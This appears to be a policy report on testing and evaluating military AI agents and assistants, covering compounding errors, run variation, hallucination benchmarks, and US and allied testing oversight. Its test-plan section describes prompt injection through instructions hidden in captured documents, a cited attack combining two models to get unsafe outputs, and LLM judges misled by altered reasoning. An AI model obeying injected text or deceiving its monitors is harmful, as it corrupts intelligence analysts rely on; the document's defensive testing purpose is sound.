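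| Group | What existing tests assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one; they can list the inputs in advance; they know every tool and database the system will connect to |
| Stability | Repeated trials sample the same stable process; results stay valid until someone declares a change; the goal stays fixed |
| Composability | Each part behaves in the complete system as it did alone |
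| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the authority and time to stop it |

Richard and colleagues argue that agents weaken all eight, and illustrate this with invented examples from command and control.

Specifiability is a problem for an agent that recommends where to send units, because testers know which units and data feeds exist but cannot list every move the agent might construct from them. One recommendation might move a maintenance unit between two support areas. Another might remove the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who sorts outputs by type would class both as "unit reassignment" and might test only the first. Testers would do better to sort moves by who has to authorise them and what they leave exposed.

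The example used for stability is an agent that maintains a shared picture of the sea around a group of warships. Its memory carries over from one watch to the next and mixes what the sensors observed with what the agent inferred, so the officer coming on duty can't tell an old inference from a radar contact. Because no one has changed the software, no rule requires a new test, even though the agent now behaves differently than it did when it was tested. Wiping its memory would restore the tested state but remove the continuity that makes the agent useful.

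Testing for composability means checking whether components that work separately also work together. For example, a planning agent might delegate supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans assume different positions and timings for the same forces. Testing each subagent alone cannot reveal the contradiction. Staff officers used to find such conflicts by talking to one another, but the agent has replaced those conversations. Combining models can also weaken security. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, attackers obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two models together, while each model alone produced them less than 3% of the time.

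The agent that moves units also illustrates supervisability. It produces recommendations continuously, so the officer who approves them has the least time for each one when the fighting is heaviest. If the officer approves nearly everything, the agent is in effect making the decisions. Richard and colleagues want forces to record how often and why officers reject recommendations. Planting errors among the recommendations would help show whether a high approval rate reflects a good agent or careless review.

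### Fifty steps at 99%

If errors are independent, an agent that succeeds at 99% of its steps completes a 50-step task without an error only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To complete 95% of such tasks without an error, it would need to succeed at about 99.9% of its steps.

Errors are often not independent, because each output becomes the input to the next step. An agent that places an enemy battery in the wrong valley may then search the wrong images and plan the wrong route. Mistakes also cluster in hard tasks, and performance can change as a task gets longer. These invented cases show how much this matters:

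| What happens over 50 steps | Tasks completed without a lasting error |
|---|---|
| Every step succeeds 99% of the time, independently | 61% |
| The same, but the agent finds and repairs half its errors | 78% |
| Steps succeed 99% of the time in the first half and 97% in the second | 36% |
| Four tasks in five are easy (100% per step) and one is hard (95% per step) | 82% |

In the last case, the agent has the same average success per step as in the first but completes far more tasks. However, it completes only 8% of the hard tasks, so the improvement does not help a unit that gets those. Testers therefore cannot calculate an agent's reliability on long tasks from its average success per step. They have to run whole tasks, including hard ones, and examine the steps as well as the results.

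### Why one run is not enough

Language models can give different answers to identical inputs, even with settings that users expect to prevent this. An early difference can change everything an agent does afterwards. In another example from Richard and colleagues, two headquarters give the same planning agent the same problem and receive different options, although neither staff has made a mistake.

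Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right when testers run each task once. It might always succeed at those 80 tasks and fail at the other 20, or it might have an 80% chance of succeeding at each task. Testers cannot distinguish these cases with one run per task, but they can with ten. In the first case, the agent would succeed all ten times on 80 tasks, and in the second, on only about 11.

The difference matters to a commander. If the first agent's failures have something in common, such as reports in a particular language, forces can stop using it for those tasks. The second agent can fail on any task, but running it twice and comparing the results would expose many of its errors, because about a third of the time one run would be right and the other wrong.

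Repeated runs show how much an agent's results vary, but testers still need many different tasks to estimate how often it succeeds. The first agent gives the same result every time it repeats a task, so 1,000 runs of the same 100 tasks give no better estimate of its overall success than 100 runs.

Testers also need to know how much results vary between runs before they can recognise an improvement. Richard and colleagues cite a review of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which seven of the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary differences between runs. A vendor who compares one good run of a new design with one bad run of the old one could report an improvement that doesn't exist.

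### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim about how a whole agent system will behave. They propose ten narrower claims that an assurance case might support instead, and survey possible evidence for each. In plainer words, with one kind of evidence for each:

| Group | Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Forces trust the agent only in a stated role and context | Scenarios sampled from written operating conditions |
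| | Testers can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan even if the final answer looks acceptable | Checks of the recorded steps |
| | Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before the agent carries them out | Attempts to make the agent break a rule |
| Stability | Testers can separate a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Repeated runs of the same task |
| | They can find its cause and distinguish a justified change of priorities from drift | Replays in which testers alter one memory at a time |
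| | Corrections reach everything that depends on the old information in time for the mission | Withdrawing a fact and searching for what remains of it |
| Composability | Testers can confirm for the whole system what they found for its parts, and explain any difference | The same scenarios with the agents arranged differently |
| | They can observe and describe what passes between agents | Distorted messages |
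| | They can trace a failure to its origin and see how it spread | Faults planted where one agent hands work to another |
| | They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in combination | Monitoring of the assembled system |

The claim about rules is probably most useful for dangerous actions. Software can block every weapon-release command that lacks an officer's authorisation, and testers can check the block without predicting what the agent will plan. But someone has to be able to write the rule precisely, and "do not leave the main force exposed" is much harder to turn into a check than "do not send this command without a valid approval".

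Checking recorded steps is slow, so developers often use another language model as a judge. Some of these judges come close to human reviewers on software tasks, but none did well on every type of task in the first expert-annotated benchmark. Rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdict. In one study, altering an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised the rate of wrongly favourable verdicts by up to 90%. Judges can help people choose which runs to examine, but they are a poor basis for certifying an agent.

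Richard and colleagues used only public documents about testing, so classified programmes may have solved some of these problems, and experienced testers may do useful things that no manual describes. They ran no experiments and mostly inferred the weaknesses by comparing agents' behaviour with the assumptions behind test methods, although other researchers have measured the variation between runs. Many of the proposed methods come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. None of the ten claims covers whether an operator can supervise the agent, because the study did not include the research on people needed to answer that.

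### How often current models guess

Inventing facts is the best-known fault of language models, and the published rates are easy to misread. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 factual questions across 42 topics. It measures what a model recalls and whether it declines to answer when it does not know. In October and November 2026 results on the current version, leading models guessed on 4% to 59% of the questions they could not answer correctly. The low figure is for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*), and the high one is for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

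These figures are not the share of all answers that are wrong. The firm divides wrong answers by everything that was not correct, which includes partial answers and refusals. So

share of all questions answered wrongly = (1 − share answered correctly) × guess rate.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12% of all questions wrong. Its guess rate, the share of questions not answered correctly that it gets wrong, is therefore about 57%. A weaker model that answered 40% correctly and guessed wrong on 20% of the rest would also get 12% of all questions wrong. Its guess rate would look much better, at 20%, but a user would get far fewer correct answers from it.

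The rate also depends on a model's effort setting, which limits how much computing it spends on a question. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon guesses 4% of the time at medium effort. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese report on the model's release, gives 11%, which is the rate at high effort. Testers should use the setting that the unit will use.

Hallucination rates from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest because vendors have since replaced the models tested. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark from that year, on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions and invented answers about non-existent things up to 94% of the time. A single version change can make a large difference. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a guess rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for OpenAI's previous model.

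### A test plan for an intelligence assistant

A model's error rate on general knowledge questions does not measure how often an assistant working from intelligence reports will make mistakes. The reports supply facts that the model would otherwise have to recall, but the assistant can still misread a report, overlook one or combine two incorrectly.

Consider an assistant that reads a folder of 40 reports, writes a one-page summary and answers questions about possible targets. Testers could prepare 200 folders from exercises and past operations that the vendor has never seen. Analysts would list the facts that each summary must contain, in the same way that people label test images. The pass marks here are invented:

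| What testers measure | How they measure it | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Check every statement against the reports | At most 0.5% of statements lack support |
| Missed facts | Count the listed facts that the summary leaves out | Includes 95% of listed facts and 99% of those about protected sites |
| Abstention | Ask questions, a quarter of which the folder cannot answer | Declines 95% of unanswerable questions and at most 5% of the others |
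| Hostile instructions | Hide instructions in some reports and compare the results with clean copies | No attack succeeds in 300 attempts |
| Variation between runs | Run each folder ten times | Same main conclusion at least nine times for 95% of folders |
| Comparison with analysts | Give analysts the same folders and deadline | Fewer invented and missed facts than the analysts |
| New versions | Repeat the whole plan | Every mark met again |

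**Invented and missed facts.** A low error rate per statement can still put errors in many summaries. If each summary contains 20 statements, 1% of statements are invented, and errors are independent, about 18% of summaries will contain at least one invented statement. At the pass mark of 0.5%, the share would be nearly 10%. Reviewers should open the report that the assistant cites for each statement, because a real report may not support the statement that cites it. They should also count invented locations separately, since a false coordinate can do more harm than a wrong date.

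Missed facts are harder for a reader to notice. A civilian test, GDP.pdf, gives some idea of how hard it is for models to answer completely. Models answer questions about 100 professional documents totalling 4,592 pages, and get credit for a task only if the answer satisfies every criterion that experts wrote. The best model did so on 33.2% of tasks in September, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and Gemini 4 Neon reached 33.4% in November. Most of the content could still be right, since a model that met each of 13 criteria 92% of the time would satisfy all 13 on only about a third of tasks. But one omission can make a targeting summary dangerous. Testers could place a report that a barracks has become a clinic at the start of one folder, in the middle of another and in a footnote of a third, to see where the assistant overlooks it.

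Testers have to count needless refusals as well as invented answers, because an assistant that declines every question never invents one. The right balance between the two depends on the task. If an analyst asks whether civilians are in a building, a refusal that sends the analyst back to the images is much better than a guess. But frequent refusals on routine questions, such as what equipment a unit usually has, may waste more time than the assistant saves.

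**Hostile instructions.** An intelligence assistant reads text that the enemy may have written, including web pages, intercepted messages and captured documents. A language model receives both its instructions and its source material as text, so a sentence in a captured document can act as a command. A format check won't catch it, because the sentence is ordinary text. To test for this, testers might copy a folder of documents and hide in the copy an instruction to leave a certain bridge out of every summary. They should run the assistant several times on each folder, or they could mistake ordinary variation for an attack. If the bridge appears in nine of ten summaries of the original folder but only two of ten summaries of the altered one, the attack is almost certainly working.

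Huxiu reports that such attacks had a 0% success rate against Gemini 4 Carbon in Google's own tests. That is encouraging, but the result covers only the attacks Google tried. A military red team should write its own attacks, revise them each time they fail, and check whether the assistant opened a forbidden file or sent information elsewhere, even if its summary looks normal.

To measure how much the assistant's output varies, testers should repeat runs with the same version, settings, tools and starting memory. They should compare conclusions rather than wording, since two summaries can report the same facts in different sentences. Analysts also miss and invent things, so reviewers should grade the analysts' and the assistant's summaries in the same format without knowing who or what wrote each one. As with other decision aids, the tests should also include analysts working with the assistant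 and count the time they spend checking its output. Kane and Chaudhry want independent testers to make such comparisons on classified operational data and to measure how closely operators check the output at wartime speed.

**New versions.** Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on an overall index but 14 points lower on one coding test, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. A unit that looked only at the overall score might have installed a version that wrote worse summaries. Changes to the assistant's instructions, tools or stored memory also call for new tests, because they can alter its behaviour even when the model stays the same.

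The main obstacle is the amount of checking. If each of 200 summaries contains 20 statements, reviewers have 4,000 statements to check per run. At a minute each, this takes about 67 hours for one run and 670 for ten. Testers could check one run completely, use software to find where the other nine differ from it, and have people examine those differences. The Pentagon wants to adopt new models within 30 days of release, and even this reduced checking is a lot of work to fit into that time.

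Even a test with 200 folders may miss a small decline. If the old version summarizes 85% of one set of 200 folders acceptably and the new version 80% of a different 200, the difference is 5 points, with a margin of error of about 7. Giving both versions the same folders usually makes the comparison more precise. Testers should keep some folders to reuse and add new ones each time.

### What vendors' benchmarks are good for

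Relying on the scores that vendors publish is much cheaper than testing models for military use, and Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon largely does so. They call this a "rent-a-bench" model and object that it lets vendors assess their own products. Even accurate scores on a general benchmark would not show how well a model performs military tasks. AA-Omniscience, for example, covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A model's score on these subjects is weak evidence of whether it can tell from 40 conflicting reports that an artillery unit has moved.

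Vendors' scores can also depend heavily on how they ran the test. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the figures represented its best estimate. Two Stanford researchers complained that the accompanying technical document did not even give the number of test items. The same model's 51% on AA-Omniscience does not contradict OpenAI's figure, because the tests differ, but a buyer who saw only the 4.2% could easily get the wrong impression.

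On another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set. OpenAI states that its published scores are the highest achieved at any effort level. More effort does not always raise the score. Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% on GDP.pdf at high effort but 28.0% at the next setting up.

General benchmarks are still useful for choosing which models to test. If a model often misses evidence in ordinary business documents, a buyer has good reason to doubt it will handle a folder of intelligence reports. Independent benchmarks are better for this than vendors' own, because they test competing models in the same way. They can also reveal a fault in a new version, as happened with Sol. Some include secret questions to discourage vendors from training on the test. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only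 0.2 points between scores on its public and private questions, so vendors do not seem to have gained much from seeing the public ones.

A poor general score is a stronger reason to reject a model than a good score is to accept it, but the decision to reject should still depend on the task. For example, a model that often guesses from memory may do well in an assistant that must support every statement with a report, though only a test of the complete assistant can show whether it does.

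## Who must test a system, and which tests can be waived

US law requires an operational test before a major weapon programme enters full production. It has no such rule for a language model that the Department of Defense rents from a vendor, or for a recogniser that arrives as a software update. The duty to test those systems comes mostly from the department's own policies. In January 2026, the Secretary of Defense ordered the creation of a board that can waive those policies.

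### From the developer to the approval

When a loitering munition has its own target recogniser and costs enough to count as a major programme, the manufacturer tests it first. The service that wants to buy it then runs developmental tests, usually with the manufacturer. Finally, the service's operational test agency, which is separate from the office buying the weapon, runs the operational test with ordinary soldiers using it.

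DOT&E rarely runs tests itself. It approves the operational test plan, watches the test, and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable. A senior acquisition official then decides on full production.

That official must have the report, but it doesn't have to be favourable. The law requires the department to hold the test and tell Congress the result, but the department still decides whether to buy, so DOT&E can't veto a weapon. DOT&E's influence comes from approving the test plan, which lets it insist that the test include jamming or an opposing force, and from the report, which lawmakers can read before they vote on funding.

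Congress created the office in 1983 because many members no longer trusted the test results. The services were testing weapons that they had developed and wanted to buy, and they summarised the results for Congress themselves. Critics in both parties thought the tests were too easy and the summaries too favourable. Congress therefore placed the new director outside both the services and the Pentagon offices that develop and buy weapons. The president appoints the director, the Senate confirms the choice, and the director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense.

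### Which tests the law protects

The law on operational testing covers major defence acquisition programmes, a category defined mainly by cost. It bars the manufacturer's staff from taking part in the test, except in jobs they would do in combat. Congress added a law on live-fire testing later in the 1980s, after a dispute over whether the Army had tested its Bradley armoured vehicle realistically enough. The Secretary of Defense can waive a full live-fire test by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must then explain how the department will assess the weapon instead.

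| Test or review | Source of the duty | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test of a major programme | Statute | No one in the department, in the normal process |
| Live-fire test | Statute | The Secretary of Defense, with a certificate to Congress |
| Senior review of an autonomous weapon | Directive 3000.09 | The Deputy Secretary of Defense, for urgent military need |
| Independent test data and other methods for AI | Department manuals and guidebooks | Department officials |

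The statutes suit the munition better than its recogniser, because they tie the operational test to a production decision, which the department makes once. If the manufacturer retrains the recogniser a month later, no statute requires soldiers to test it again. Department policy may call for a new test, but the department can waive its own policy.

### Directive 3000.09

A separate policy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive bans nothing and does not require a "human in the loop". An organisation in the department that wants to develop such a weapon must go through a review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption.

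The directive's latest public version appears to be that of 25 January 2023, which, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), revises the 2012 original without radically changing it. It requires senior officials to review a weapon before development and again before fielding. They look for evidence of realistic developmental and operational tests, and the directive calls for repeat tests when the software changes. As written, these requirements are closer to what AI needs than those in the statutes.

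However, the exemptions are wide. They include cyber weapons and systems that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles under human supervision, so a Patriot battery in automatic-fire mode would probably be exempt. Recognition software that only proposes targets to a person falls outside the directive's definition. If Maven did recommend the school in Minab as a target, the directive would not have required a senior review of Maven.

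The definition of "autonomous weapons" determines who faces a review, so disagreement about it matters in practice. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means.

Outsiders also can't tell how the review works in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss any particular system when a reporter asked in 2023 which weapons had been through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), so there is no public count of weapons that passed, failed or received a waiver. Human Rights Watch says the department is serious about having a process but considers the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

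### The cuts at DOT&E

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop functions that were redundant or that no statute required, and to reduce its civilian staff. GAO published the number of authorised civilian posts before and after, grouped here into broader areas:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, naval and land warfare | 48 | 14 | 19 |
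| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office lost two-thirds of its civilian posts within weeks and had regained about a quarter of those lost by January. The cyber team is nearly back to its old size, but the teams for air, naval and land warfare, which would cover most drones, boats and vehicles, have 40% of their former posts.

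Press reports give different figures from GAO's. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* reports a fall from 94 employees to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The 30 civilians match GAO's count for June 2025. The 94 may differ from GAO's earlier figure of 89 because GAO counts authorised civilian posts, while 94 may be the number of people on some earlier date or include a few whom GAO excludes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the cut at nearly 100 civilian posts. That can't be right on GAO's figures, because the office had only 89 civilian posts before the cut. The number looks more like the office's old size than the size of the cut.

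Hegseth put the savings at more than $300 million a year. That would be about $5 million for each of the 59 posts lost in the first month, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere, presumably contracts. Defense-Aerospace reports that contractor support ended outright, but the stop was evidently not permanent. GAO found that a stoppage on one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, because the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre under contract to DOT&E, manages the repository that holds the data. GAO suggests that Congress consider whether the department needs its own repository.

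DOT&E also shortened its oversight list, which names the programmes whose testing it follows. The list had 237 programmes in fiscal 2021, 265 in 2024 and 173 in 2025. GAO attributes the fall of 92 from 2024 to 2025 to several factors, so the staff cuts alone do not explain it. Programmes also leave such a list routinely when they finish testing or the department cancels them.

The shorter list did not make up for the lost staff. The list had about three programmes for each civilian post before the cuts (265 for 89), nearly six just after them (173 for 30) and nearly four in January 2026 (173 for 45). This ratio is crude, because one fighter aircraft can take more work to assess than ten radios, but it fits the accounts of DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programmes. They told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both.

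GAO concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the office's capacity, although it had streamlined some processes. The action officers told GAO that the loss of staff and expertise raised the risk of weapons reaching forces with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The officers have an interest in a larger office, but they are also best placed to know what they no longer check. GAO did not identify a faulty system that had reached forces because of the cuts. A confirmed case would be slow to appear, since an overstretched office may not notice a shortfall.

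A letter published by Senator Warren's office in August 2026 goes further than GAO, calling the reorganisation a "purge" that created "significant and unnecessary risk" and objecting to the removal of DOT&E's annual reports from its website. The administration's latest budget request would cut DOT&E's funding again, by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026, DOT&E was analysing its workload and staffing in response to questions from Congress.

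### The faster route

The most important gap for AI may be the programmes that were never on DOT&E's list. The middle tier of acquisition lets programmes prototype and field equipment quickly without many of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on this route. DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to widen its coverage of these efforts.

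If the 15 are the largest and riskiest, they could account for far more than 14% of the money and danger, but no published figure shows whether they do. The other 95 or so are still tested, but by people who work for the service buying the equipment, which is the arrangement Congress distrusted in 1983.

Action officers warned GAO that the services could choose the faster route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, though they did not accuse any programme of doing so. A service can have legitimate reasons to want speed, and a cheap drone may need less formal testing than a bomber. But many programmes on this route begin with immature technologies, as GAO found in its annual weapons assessment, so they are poor candidates for lighter testing. GAO asks Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee such programmes in some form.

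### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), a name the Department of Defense has also used since 2025, issued a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. The strategy requires the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. This authority does not extend to the operational-test and live-fire laws, but it covers the manual that requires a test set independent of the developer's data, the guidebooks and, going by the text alone, Directive 3000.09.

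The strategy calls for an end to "blockers" and mentions test and evaluation in the same sentence, next to data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring. It is slightly unclear whether the sentence means that tests are blockers or that blockers hold up tests. It more likely means that tests are blockers, since it goes on to mention "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding".

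The unclassified text sets no criteria for a waiver. It does not require the board to consult DOT&E, tell the unit that will receive the system, or publish what it has waived, and there appears to be no public list of its decisions. A waiver can be sensible, such as when a second agency wants to repeat a test that another has just completed. But a waiver can also leave a condition untested, and a commander who doesn't know about the waiver can't allow for that.

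Since August 2025 the Pentagon's AI office has reported to the same under secretary who sets up the board. The office that wrote the 2025 guidebook on developmental testing also reported to that under secretary. An official with a deadline for fielding AI can therefore also waive test requirements for AI projects. DOT&E is outside this reporting chain, but it has half as many civilian posts as before.

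The strategy also directs the AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". At the pace of Google's releases in autumn 2026, testers would have two or three new versions from that vendor alone to assess at any time. Access to models before release would make the deadline easier to meet, but the strategy does not mention it. Testers could also run a full set of tests on the first version and a shorter set on its successors, though this might miss a small decline.

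Hegseth justifies the haste by arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but the strategy offers no good way to find out later whether he was right. It orders measurement of deployment speed, the length of operational cycles, amount of use and effect on missions, and it makes future funding depend mainly on the last two. Effect on missions could capture reliability if someone defined it well. Amount of use could mislead, because people with automation bias will readily use a system that is often wrong. The strategy orders a benchmark for only one property of a model, "objectivity", by which it means freedom from ideological tuning.

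### NSPM-11 and the Senate's bill

Five months later the president issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which puts more weight on testing. It dates from 5 June, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum also calls for rapid adoption, but it names assurance as one of four policy pillars and says agencies "shall" implement rigorous measures that include testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It is not a statute, so on a literal reading the board could waive this requirement too. In practice, a board under an under secretary can hardly overrule the president, though it could decide that a very light test is rigorous enough.

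The memorandum set several deadlines that bear on testing:

| Task | Due | Public result |
|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09, then review it every year | Early September 2026 | No new version apparent |
| Plan for advanced computing, including an AI test range | Early September 2026 | None apparent; the range depends on funding |
| Standard methods for testing national security AI | Early October 2026 | None apparent |

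Officials may have met the deadlines even though the standard methods aren't public. The methods may be classified, and they go to two White House officials for review before any publication. But a vendor or small unit without access to classified documents can't use them yet, so the older manuals remain the practical guide.

The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system on which forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This seems mainly intended to stop vendors from switching off or restricting their models in wartime. It could also help testers a good deal, because it would stop a vendor from quietly replacing the version that testers approved. However, the memorandum doesn't require anyone to repeat the tests before approving a change, so the contract would have to require that.

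The memorandum also sets a demanding standard for robustness, which it defines as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. It calls for all adopted AI to be designed to this standard. The British definition requires only that a system avoid catastrophic failure outside those conditions. Under the American definition, a strict tester might fail all the landmine detectors that did worse outside Italy, depending on the level of performance required.

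Congress could make some of this permanent. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for testing. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. DOT&E would have to ensure that they work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", and the department would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

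If the review were written into statute, a board that can waive only non-statutory requirements could not waive it. The records and the repository would also help investigators examine a failed drone or a mistaken strike. But the draft gives DOT&E a large new task in the same year that the administration wants to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. Without people to do the work, a legal duty to test could lead to signed approvals with little testing behind them. The draft is also only a committee's text and binds no one unless it becomes law.

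### Responsible AI and the renamed office

Most AI projects never come under DOT&E review. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, was supposed to give these projects guidance and tools through its Responsible AI Division. Officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. The services and agencies carry out the work themselves.

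The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to GAO's October audit, as reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks (45%) in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished.

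Neither figure measures testing directly, because one of the ten posts was for an ethicist and the 64 tasks cover governance and training as well as tests. A service can also test its recogniser without help from the centre, so the damage is more likely to show in small projects that have no testers of their own.

The council through which the services coordinate responsible-AI work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises the GAO audit. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they ran into during that period. The council has since resumed, but it has no charter, and GAO warns that it could lapse again. A Marine Corps respondent reported that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said that vendors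 revealed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while three did not know. Six of the ten had identified operational risks. Ten projects out of at least 378 can't show how common such gaps are, and the survey dates from the summer of 2025, before the new strategy. But if a project's own staff don't know whether anyone will monitor it, they probably haven't planned for changes in its error rate.

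GAO recommended chartering the council and addressing the division's staffing. The department agreed with both recommendations, which were still open in late October.

On 13 November the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). This followed a presidential order in September that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence". The announcement promised that existing programmes would continue uninterrupted and did not mention testing. The new term does not change existing AI regulations (Vincent, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026). The name change alone therefore seems to have left tests and requirements as they were.

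The changes to the office's website, which now names only the head of the office and the principal deputy, may matter more. Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who runs the Maven Smart System. An anonymous source said the director appointed in the summer had left the post and several other senior jobs were empty. A tester who finds a fault in Maven can report it internally, but allied forces, vendors and members of Congress may find it much harder to learn who has to act on the report.

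### Britain and Europe

Britain has no statutory counterpart to DOT&E. The UK Ministry of Defence sets its rules for AI in JSP 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI, which is policy rather than law. The ministry relies on its own organisations to follow the rules, and each appoints a senior officer responsible for AI. The directive suits AI better than the American statutes in one respect, because it requires retesting after an update whatever the system costs.

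Uncrewed aircraft must also satisfy Britain's Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator within the ministry. It checks whether an aircraft is safe to fly, so a drone that misses its targets could still meet its standards. Britain publishes nothing comparable to DOT&E's annual report, so outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly projects follow the rules.

NATO can't approve or reject its members' weapons. Its principles for responsible AI, adopted in 2021, include reliability and call for testing throughout a system's life, but each member applies them through its own procedures. The alliance's revised AI strategy of 2024 aims for shared testing facilities and methods. Shared facilities would help small members that can't afford their own ranges and red teams, and a common method would let allies judge each other's results.

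The European Defence Agency, which helps EU members cooperate on defence, has published work on trustworthy military AI but likewise can't compel a member to test anything. The European Union's AI Act sets binding testing rules for high-risk civilian systems but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. A national parliament can do more. The German parliament's condition on series orders of Virtus and HX-2 gives those two purchases something like the protection that American law gives a major programme.

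### China, Israel and Ukraine

China's military regulations, in force since February 2022, set out a sequence of performance tests, operational tests and assessment in service for equipment in general. On paper, this sequence resembles the American one and extends further into a weapon's life. The test organisations belong to the military, which publishes no series of results like DOT&E's, so outsiders can't tell how often weapons fail or whether officers waive tests when their superiors want a weapon quickly.

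Israel publishes little about how it tests military AI. The most detailed account of a test comes from anonymous officers, who said the army's own intelligence staff checked a sample of the names Lavender produced. The military disputes their account and has not described any independent test of the system.

Ukraine has shortened its peacetime procedures so that new weapons can reach units quickly. The defence ministry approves a weapon for use, and much of the evidence about its performance then comes from the units that fire it. A weapon can have approval for front-line use despite poor results there, as the HX-2 did. A foreign buyer can conclude from such approval that soldiers may use the drone, but still has to ask for its hit rate.

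## Deciding to field a system and checking it in service

Ukraine approves weapons before much is known about their performance, while American law requires major weapons to be tested first. The Pentagon's current leaders, however, want to test less and deliver sooner. Either order can be right, depending mostly on how soon someone would notice a bad system and whom it could harm before then.

### The case for fielding early

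Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the American case for fielding weapons sooner in a November 2025 speech, transcribed in Rev's *Hegseth at National War College*: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that the department buys something disappointing, while operational risk falls on troops who have to fight without the weapon. Because troops can't use a weapon that is still in testing, Hegseth prefers an "85% solution" now to a perfect one that never arrives. The old process often took over 300 days to approve a single requirements document, by which time the threat had changed. Hegseth also expects software to improve after delivery, with updates as routine as a smartphone's.

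In the speech, Hegseth called testing essential "early and often" at certain stages, but objected to "testing for the sake of testing" and to excessive oversight.

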